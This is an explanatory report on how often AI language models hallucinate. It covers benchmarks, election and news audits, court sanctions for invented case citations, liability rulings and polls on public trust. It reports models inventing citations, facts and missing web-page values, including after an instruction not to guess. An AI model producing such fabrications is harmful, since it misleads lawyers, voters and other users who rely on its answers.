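In the 2025 results, no model was the most reliable in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Some weaker models also did well in one field. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. These rankings are out of date, but anyone choosing a model should probably still look at the results for their own field, such as health for a hospital, and ignore the overall ranking.

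The leaderboard doesn't show which subject is hardest, because Artificial Analysis scales the results within each subject. The best model in each subject appears in green and the worst in red, so a model could be green in law and still give more false answers there than in a field where it appears red.

All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Artificial Analysis tests other languages, from Chinese to Yoruba, with Global-MMLU-Lite, which has about 400 questions per language. But this multiple-choice test counts only right answers, so it can show that a model gets fewer questions right in Swahili, but not whether it is more likely to make up an answer. Models probably give more false answers on subjects that training text rarely covers, such as local law in a country with few websites, but neither test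 measures this.

Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), but hallucination rate had no consistent relationship with size. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it guessed less. General ability was also a poor predictor. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's overall index at the time but badly on this test. These results would be expected if storing facts depends on size and training text, while declining to answer depends mostly on how the developer rewards the model in later training.

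More reasoning makes little difference to Claude Fable 5.2, at least among its higher settings.

| Effort setting | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

The choice of the 3,000 questions alone gives each net score a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The same questions were used at every setting, so the comparison between settings is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests, but the gain is still small. Thinking for longer can help a model recall a fact or notice a contradiction, but it can't supply a date that the model never learned.

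### What developers report

Developers also publish figures for their own models, which usually look much better. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI tested models on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer replies with a factual error, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer.

A relative reduction is hard to use without the starting error rate. If 30% of the older model's replies contained an error, a 68% reduction would leave 9.6%, and if 5% did, it would leave 1.6%. OpenAI also attributes part of Sol's improvement to better use of the sources it finds, so the 68% figure doesn't show how much more the model can recall or how much less it guesses.

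OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* likewise presents that model as a significant step up in factuality. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates hallucination in Terra on cases flagged by users. Such cases help find failures but are a poor basis for estimating how common they are. People mostly flag a reply when something is wrong with it, so the older model's error rate on these cases will be far above its rate in ordinary use. A new model would look better on them even if it made as many mistakes as the older model elsewhere, for the same reason that model B beat model A above.

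Even on a representative sample, the size of an improvement depends on whether one counts claims or responses. In 2025, OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were false fell 65%, from 12.7% to 4.5%, while the share of responses with at least one major false claim fell 78%, from 22.0% to 4.8%.

Not every new model is an improvement, as Claude Mythos 5.1's slightly lower net score than its predecessor's shows.

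### Hard questions and everyday use

The ChatGPT figures also show that error rates can be much higher on a hard test than in ordinary use. GPT-5 at high effort gave wrong answers to about 49% of AA-Omniscience's questions, while gpt-5-thinking, from the same family, got 4.5% of its claims wrong in real conversations. Browsing explains part of the gap, and so does counting claims instead of questions, because a long reply contains many claims that are easy to get right. But much of the gap must come from the questions themselves, since few people ask a chatbot for facts as specialized as the heating value of coal coke.

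How often a person gets false answers depends on what share of their questions are hard. Suppose a model gives false answers to 12% of questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience and to 0.5% of easier ones. Someone who asks one hard question in every twenty will get false answers about 1.1% of the time, while a specialist whose questions are half hard ones will get them about 6.3% of the time. AA-Omniscience provides an estimate of the 12%, but it doesn't measure the error rate on easier questions or the share of hard questions a person asks.

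The gpt-5-thinking responses were long, with an average of 7.2 correct claims each. At an error rate of 4.5%, that implies about one false claim for every three responses, but only about one response in 21 contained a major false claim. So most of the false claims were either minor or concentrated in a few bad responses, and a test with one short answer per question can't distinguish between these possibilities.

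Everyday use is also harder than the AA-Omniscience test in some ways. People ask vague questions and build mistaken assumptions into them, while the test's questions have been through a process designed to remove ambiguity. The test questions also come with an explicit reminder that it is fine not to know, which few people include when they ask a chatbot something.

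## How often do models err when they have documents or search?

Looking facts up removes most of the errors that models make on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 without search, it got 49% right. The settings differed, so search may not explain the whole gap. The score with search leaves little room for improvement, since an estimated 3% of the test's own answers are wrong.

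Search reduces errors less when the answer has to be long, specialised or up to date. In early 2026, the best system in Fan and colleagues' tests still failed to support about 30% of its claims on harder questions. In October 2026, some widely used chatbots still got voting deadlines wrong.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes retrieval as two steps, each of which can introduce errors. A typical system first converts the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses it to find related documents. It then passes their text to the model, which writes an answer. A chatbot with web search works similarly, but the model writes queries for a search engine and may open only some of the results.

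A search can return a document that is about the right subject but doesn't answer the question. For example, a ruling that a higher court later overturned may closely match a legal question, and a page with last year's deadline may closely match a question about registering to vote. The document can also be false, and an answer that follows it faithfully will repeat the falsehood.

A model can misread even a good document, for example by dropping an exception or confusing two dates. It can also cite the document for something that isn't in it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, citing the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the citation details are correct, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

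If no document contains the answer, the model may guess. Suppose a system finds a suitable document for a share $r$ of questions and misreads a share $m$ of those documents. When it finds nothing, it gives a wrong guess on a share $g$ of the questions. Its share of wrong answers is then

$$rm+(1-r)g.$$

With invented values of $r=0.9$, $m=0.05$ and $g=0.6$, this comes to 10.5%. The search fails on only one question in ten, but guesses after a failed search produce more than half of the wrong answers. Cutting $g$ to 0.1 would lower the total to 5.5%, while perfect reading would lower it only to 6%. So how readily a model abstains still matters a great deal, even when search is good.

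### Conversations that require citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three rounds. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the grading program samples up to five checkable claims from each reply. It searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. Programming replies rarely have citations, so the program marks the whole reply as a hallucination if the code installs or imports something that doesn't exist, or calls an invented function.

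This standard measures whether claims are grounded, not whether they are true, so the rates below are not shares of false statements.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
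| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

These were the newest models that Fan and colleagues tested with search, in February 2026, and newer ones have since replaced both. Search helped greatly with research papers and medical guidelines, which the models cited from memory when they couldn't search. In law, it helped Claude somewhat but didn't help GPT. Claude's programming replies were slightly worse with search.

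Most of the remaining failures involved real sources. On research questions with search, 7.0% of Claude's claims had a faulty reference and 29.5% had content that the source didn't support. For GPT, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Checking only that each source existed would have caught about a quarter of Claude's hallucinated claims and an eighth of GPT's.

The models erred partly because they couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why GPT had a higher error rate than Claude, since GPT cited research papers more often and Claude relied more on encyclopaedias and similar pages. If so, GPT's rate was higher partly because it chose better sources that it couldn't read.

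In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model's input includes its own earlier replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first round reappeared later. In programming, the rates fell because conversations that began with a broad request narrowed to fixing a particular function.

The questions are deliberately difficult. Half of the research questions, for example, come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The grading is also imperfect. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims by hand and agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The grading program agreed with them 87.9% of the time. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little, but a fall from 84% to 30% is far too large for grading errors to explain.

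### Working from a supplied text

A model that is given the whole text doesn't need to search for it. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarise documents. The original version used an automatic judge, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara and several universities, found that models still frequently contradicted the text or added information it didn't support.

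Vectara has since moved to a larger and much harder set of documents, meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model's rate on the old documents can't be compared with another's on the new ones. The rates also depend on whether the judge counts a reasonable inference as unsupported.

Google's FACTS benchmark also tests factual accuracy, and models did better on it with search tools. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the test and made the top-scoring model. Google keeps some questions private and uses outside data, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. The conflict of interest casts more doubt on the ranking than on the finding that search helps.

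Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* (2026), published by a marketplace where AI agents sell services to each other, reports a small September 2026 test of whether models invent missing information. Sixteen models had to extract details from web pages. Some of the details were missing, and each page contained a decoy, such as an old price where there was no current one. The models invented a value for 70.7% of the missing details, and for 20.2% when they were instructed to leave missing details blank and not to guess.

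GPT-6 Luna's inventions on 36 pages, for example, fell from 25 to 5. Each model had only one run under each condition, and the pages were designed to trick them, so neither percentage is a good estimate for ordinary web pages. But one line of instructions reduced inventions in all 16 models.

### Legal work

The best current figures for work from supplied documents come from law. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice, built by Harvey, a legal AI company. In one task from the public set, an agent receives the contracts of a company that is for sale and must write a report on which ones restrict a change of ownership.

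Three language models grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and each gives credit only if the work meets every one. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* justifies this rule on the grounds that a memo that catches eight of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful to a client, because either of the two it missed could ruin the deal.

Version 1.1 also checks the work against the source documents. A hallucination is *material* if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a single one reduces the score for the task to zero. These are selected results from December 2026:

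| Model (all at maximum effort) | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Hallucination explains little of why the top score was only 20.8%. Astra for Law, which earned that score, made about four material hallucinations in the whole test, or 0.03 per task. These can account for only about 3 of the 79 points it lost. Nearly all the rest must come from criteria it didn't meet, such as an issue it overlooked. A model must meet every criterion to complete a task, which is a strict standard when the list is long. One of Harvey's tasks has 57 criteria, and a model with an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each one would complete such a task less than 4% of the time.

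By contrast, Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met the most criteria of any model in the top 15 but also made the most material hallucinations. Its legal work would therefore look the best of the 15 to someone who didn't check the facts. Claude Fable 5.2 also did surprisingly badly. It leads the closed-book test AA-Omniscience, but at maximum effort it made more than ten times as many material hallucinations per task as GPT-6.2 Astra, so knowing many facts is evidently a different ability from sticking to the documents.

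Older figures for legal software are still in circulation. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested legal research tools whose makers had promised to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of research queries. Those products are now more than two years old. The 17% is also a share of queries, so the difference between it and 0.03 per task doesn't measure progress.

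### Voting information

Tests like these use models under controlled conditions, but before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations audited the products that voters were using. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents results from a test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

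In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers had such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

Refusals complicate the comparison between languages, because a refusal leaves voters without an answer but doesn't misinform them. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

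McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), covered the test in November. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the replies that companies gave NPR. An Anthropic spokesperson said part of the research had used Claude's API, the interface for programmers, so some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's responses through the API and on the web and found them similar. That weakens Anthropic's objection, although the nonprofit made the comparison itself. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions.

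In an audit by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, 12% of responses to general questions in English were either inaccurate (6%) or outdated (6%), which is close to the other audit's 13.9%. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a higher total of 29% because it also counts the 16% of responses that were only incomplete or unclear.

The two audits also reach different conclusions about harm. ISD treats all 12% as potentially misleading, whereas Innovating for the Public Good applies that label to fewer than half of the wrong or outdated answers it found. Some of ISD's cases were certainly serious. For example, Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

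The *Washington Post* tested six chatbots on a harder task, writing voter guides for addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. Many errors came from websites that contained false information and seemed to be partly AI-generated. A model can copy such a page faithfully and still mislead the voter, so reading sources more accurately wouldn't be enough to prevent these errors.

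Omissions may now be a bigger problem than invented facts on some election questions. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that chatbots avoided some of the obvious errors of earlier models but gave voters less complete information than state and local sources did.

### News and medicine

News is difficult for a model because the right answer keeps changing. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok, it was nearly 52%, according to NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

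The same study found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This standard is much broader than hallucination, and the 90% figure is two and a half times the rate of factual errors.

Chatbots did better in other tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they correctly debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, commenting on the results, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. NPR asked about known falsehoods, which people may already have debunked online, whereas a question about this morning's news may not have a reliable answer on the web yet.

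For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation in the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses included presenting old information as current and giving one rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different ones. A chatbot can also change its answer from one day to the next, so a single test can miss errors that users will see on another day.

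On HalluHard's questions about medical guidelines, the rate of unsupported claims depended heavily on the system. With search, it was 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The questions resemble written exams and concern guidelines published before 2023. They don't measure how often a patient who describes a symptom gets harmful advice, which depends on what the patient leaves out and whether the model asks about it.

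### Comparing the rates

The table below gives what each test counted as an error and what it divided by.

| Task | Rate | What counted as an error | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited claims in law, research and medicine, Claude Opus 4.5 with search (Fan and colleagues) | 29–33% | Source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim | Sampled claims |
| Programming, same system (Fan and colleagues) | 29% | At least one invented package, import or function call | Replies |
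| Extracting details from web pages, 16 models told not to guess (Earn an Honest Dollar) | 20% | Invented value | Pages where the detail was missing |
| Legal work, five models at various settings with the fewest errors or the most (Artificial Analysis) | 0.03 to 1.68 | Hallucination that would mislead on a substantive point | Tasks (an average count) |
| Voting logistics, seven products (Gardner) | 13.9% | Wrong or outdated fact | Answers |
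| General voting questions in English (ISD) | 29% | Incomplete, unclear, wrong or outdated | Responses |
| Election news, four chatbots (Bloomberg) | Nearly 36% | At least one factual error | Answers |
| Foreign propaganda (NPR) | About 25% | Failure to debunk a false narrative correctly | Answers |

Averaging these rates into one hallucination rate would be a mistake, partly because they count different units. Suppose a model writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 5% of the claims are false. The share of answers containing an error could be anywhere from 5%, if the 50 false claims fill five answers, to 50%, if each is in a different answer. HalluHard's own averages also mix units, combining shares of claims in three subjects with a share of replies in programming.

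The tests also count different kinds of errors. An answer that omits a voter's congressional district, a true sentence with the wrong citation and an invented Senate race would each count against a model in one of these tests, but only the invented race is clearly a hallucination. The published breakdowns are detailed enough to correct for this in the two voting audits, but not for most of the tests.

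Even if every test used the same unit and definition, an average error rate would need weights for how often people do each task, and those frequencies change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week that autumn were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share on Election Day at more than 5%. Errors about voting would have counted for roughly ten times as much in that day's average, even with no change in the model.

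## What has happened when false output was not caught?

Courts provide the best public record of false output that somebody relied on, because lawyers cite earlier decisions, the other side can look them up, and judges often publish what they find. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists rulings that deal with AI-invented material. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database had 2,184 entries in October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

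### How invented cases reached a federal court

In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He normally practised in state courts and had limited access to federal decisions, so he used ChatGPT for the research.

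ChatGPT supplied decisions that seemed to fit. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, discussed the treaty's deadline and the effect of a bankruptcy, and came with a docket number, a page reference and the names of three real judges. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened next.

Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he did this before the first filing or a later one. He assumed that the decision was unpublished or hard to access, and told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up." His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

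Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they couldn't find. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief. Judge Castel then searched for the cases and ordered the lawyers to produce them. They filed excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The decision's docket number belonged to a different case. The lawyers began to admit the truth only in late May, almost three months after the first filing.

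The decisive failure came when Schwartz trusted ChatGPT over his own search. The search had failed to find a supposedly published decision under its own citation, which meant the decision probably didn't exist. LoDuca's signature added no protection because he trusted Schwartz. Only Avianca's lawyers, who had good reason to doubt the brief, treated a missing case as a sign that something was wrong.

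Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca first raised the problem.

### Who files them, and what it costs

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives the database's US figures as of 27 July 2026.

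| Year | US cases | By self-represented people | By lawyers | With a fine or other payment | Referred for discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 37 | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026 (to 27 July) | 668 | 405 | 256 | 58 | 21 |

The number of cases grew sharply in 2025 and seems to have grown more steadily since. The US total was 1,058 at the start of June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). It then rose by about 3.3 cases a day until late July and 3.4 a day from then until October. The 1,598 cases that American Legal Blogger (2026) reports for early June are the worldwide total. The same post puts growth at roughly eight cases a day, but the worldwide total rose by fewer than five a day over the next four months. Because Charlotin also adds older decisions when he finds them, these rates only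 roughly track the pace of new decisions.

About 59% of the US entries in October involved people representing themselves, and 39% involved lawyers. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64 of 100 entries to self-represented litigants and 18 to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by now.

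*AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, a guest post from November 2026, quoted a *Guardian* report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search.

Most penalties are small. Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000. The largest, $110,204, came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court found that the lawyers had removed fake cases from a filing but left in the legal claims the cases were meant to support. Some payments reimburse the opponent's legal costs and aren't fines. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes an Alabama case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in such costs and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to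 practise. People without lawyers mostly get a warning, although one entry from May 2026 records a $1,000 fine.

The share of cases with a payment fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell from 11% to 3%. These figures don't clearly support Langham's view that there is an "ongoing crackdown". Part of the drop must be delay, because many recent entries are orders for a lawyer to explain, and any penalty would come later. But individual penalties have become harsher than in *Mata*. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

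The worst outcome is a decision that rests on a false authority. In a few entries in Charlotin's database, the judge was among those who relied on invented material. In one from May 2026, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as the source of a fabricated case, and a California appeals court reversed the judgment. The usual safeguard, checking by the opposing side, is also weaker when both sides use the same kind of tool. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) reports on a judge who removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI.

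### Consultants and scientists

Outside the courts, nobody has a comparable duty to check references, so discovery depends more on luck. In July 2025, the Australian government published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients for missing their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The book didn't exist, and the review also contained other false references and a false quotation from a court judgment.

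Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings, which may be right, but readers could no longer use the references to check those findings. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. A reader who happened to know the supposed author's work discovered them.

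Governments elsewhere have had similar problems. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents.

Science relies on peer review to catch errors, but reviewers mainly judge the methods and results and seldom look up every reference. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported 100 invented references in 51 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Experts on the technology had reviewed all of these papers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a reference exists. An invented reference suggests that the authors didn't read everything they cited, but it doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

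### Who is responsible?

Courts have consistently held lawyers responsible for what they sign, whichever tool produced it. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal research product, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. Courts also consider honesty when setting penalties. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. Courts can also hold people responsible for a document they did not write, as *Mata* shows, but may not penalize everyone equally. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and accepted responsibility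 anyway.

A company may be liable for false information that its chatbot gives customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had falsely told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$800. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one.

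Developers sued over false output have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and didn't believe the claim.

A court in Munich took a much stricter view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, two related publishing companies complained about the overview shown for searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview linked the publishers to subscription traps, frequent changes of name and bills for services after phone calls that never took place. The publishers said it had mixed in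 information about companies unconnected to them.

Google argued that the overview only displayed other people's information, so the company was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. It also pointed to negative customer reviews of the publishers and said the disputed text no longer appeared.

The court held that the overview was Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for it. The legal protections for search engines and hosts of other people's material therefore didn't apply. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) summarises the reasons: the overviews use their own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users can check the sources themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German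 ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The ruling is a preliminary injunction and is narrower than some headlines suggest. It forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed claims about these two companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court awarded no damages and rejected part of the publishers' request. Security Management (2026) reported that Google announced an appeal in June. The Georgia and Munich rulings come from different legal systems and also concern different facts. ChatGPT made its false claim to one sceptical journalist, while Google showed the overview to members of the public who searched for the publisher.

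In most of these rulings, whoever presented the false statement to others was held responsible for it, whether that was a lawyer, an airline or a search company. None of the rulings required a developer to compensate a user who acted on a false answer, so for now a lawyer who trusts a chatbot bears most of the risk.

### What case counts can show

A count of court cases is not an error rate. Let $U$ be the number of filings that people prepare with AI, $q$ the share that still contain invented material when they reach the court, and $d$ the share of those that a judge notices and writes about. The number of recorded cases is then

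$$N = U\,q\,d.$$

If AI use grows fivefold, detection doubles and $q$ halves, $N$ still grows fivefold. Nobody has good figures for any of the three factors. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases known at the time could be "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. For the same reason, the fact that the database contains more self-represented people than lawyers doesn't show that they are more careless. Lee gives the same warning about his own figures.

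Some entries may not involve AI. Charlotin includes cases where a court only implied that somebody used it, and a few where its use was alleged but not confirmed. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found a clearer problem in Axis Intelligence's tracker. The tracker listed generative AI as the system involved in a Nebraska case from December 2026, although the lawyer had denied using AI to write the passage and the court hadn't established where the two fake citations came from. Other counts include more than invented material. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One concerned a different kind of failure, in which a police officer had asked Copilot for a victim statement that would make a judge weep.

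The steady flow of cases is consistent with the test results for recent models, because even a very low error rate can produce many cases. The best legal system that Artificial Analysis tested made only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, and most of the failures that Fan and colleagues found with web search involved real sources. But if people prepare 100,000 briefs with AI, each with 20 citations, and one citation in 10,000 is invented, courts will still receive 200 fake citations.

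Many filers may also be using models weaker than the best ones. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), blames free and low-cost tools for the errors of people who can't afford a lawyer. That is plausible but can't be confirmed from the database, which records the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT is the most common of the tools named, and at least 30 entries list a product sold to lawyers. An entry that lists only "ChatGPT" could refer to a current model with search or to one that is two years old.

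The delay between a filing and its penalty also makes the record look worse for current models. The Delaware fines, reported in November 2026, concerned a brief filed the year before. Even if models had stopped inventing cases this autumn, courts would still be issuing penalties for fake citations well into 2027.

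## Does people's trust match how reliable the models are?

The lawyers who filed invented cases trusted a chatbot too much, but most people say they have only limited confidence in what AI tells them. Experiments suggest that the main problem is people's poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than their overall level of trust. They accept many wrong answers and reject many right ones.

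### What people tell pollsters

Poll results depend heavily on the question. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked Americans, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" A Quinnipiac University poll, reported in AI Directory's *Quinnipiac poll more Americans use AI few trust it*, asked how much of the time they trust it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked how confident they are that information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable and factual.

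| Poll of US adults | Sample and date | High trust | Moderate trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | 1,090, November 2025 | 5% "a lot" | 45% "some" | 50% "not much" or none |
| Quinnipiac, via AI Directory | Released March 2026 | 21% most or almost all of the time | 49% only some of the time | 27% hardly ever |
| AP-NORC | 1,036, July–August 2026 | 9% extremely or very confident | About 42% (including any who didn't answer) | 49% not very or not at all confident |

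Few people in any of these polls strongly trust AI. The middle answers are harder to interpret, since "some trust" could describe someone who would believe a chatbot about a recipe but not a diagnosis. A headline about the NORC poll could therefore report either that half of Americans trust AI or that 5% do.

Trust in the AI summaries that appear above search results is growing more slowly than people's exposure to them. According to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults in August 2026 found that 58% of those who had seen such summaries trusted them at least somewhat, up from 53% a year earlier. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% now see the summaries often or extremely often, up from 45%.

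The same pollsters have better figures on workers' use of AI than on their trust in it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, based on a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults. NORC didn't ask about trust by occupation, but it found that 61% of university graduates had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 41% of people with a high school education or less.

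### Using what one distrusts

In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said they use AI for research, but only 21% said they trust its information at least most of the time. Breaking trust down by use helps explain the gap. In NORC's poll, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in it, compared with 20% of those who never did. NORC's figures imply that more than four fifths of those with no trust at all never used AI personally.

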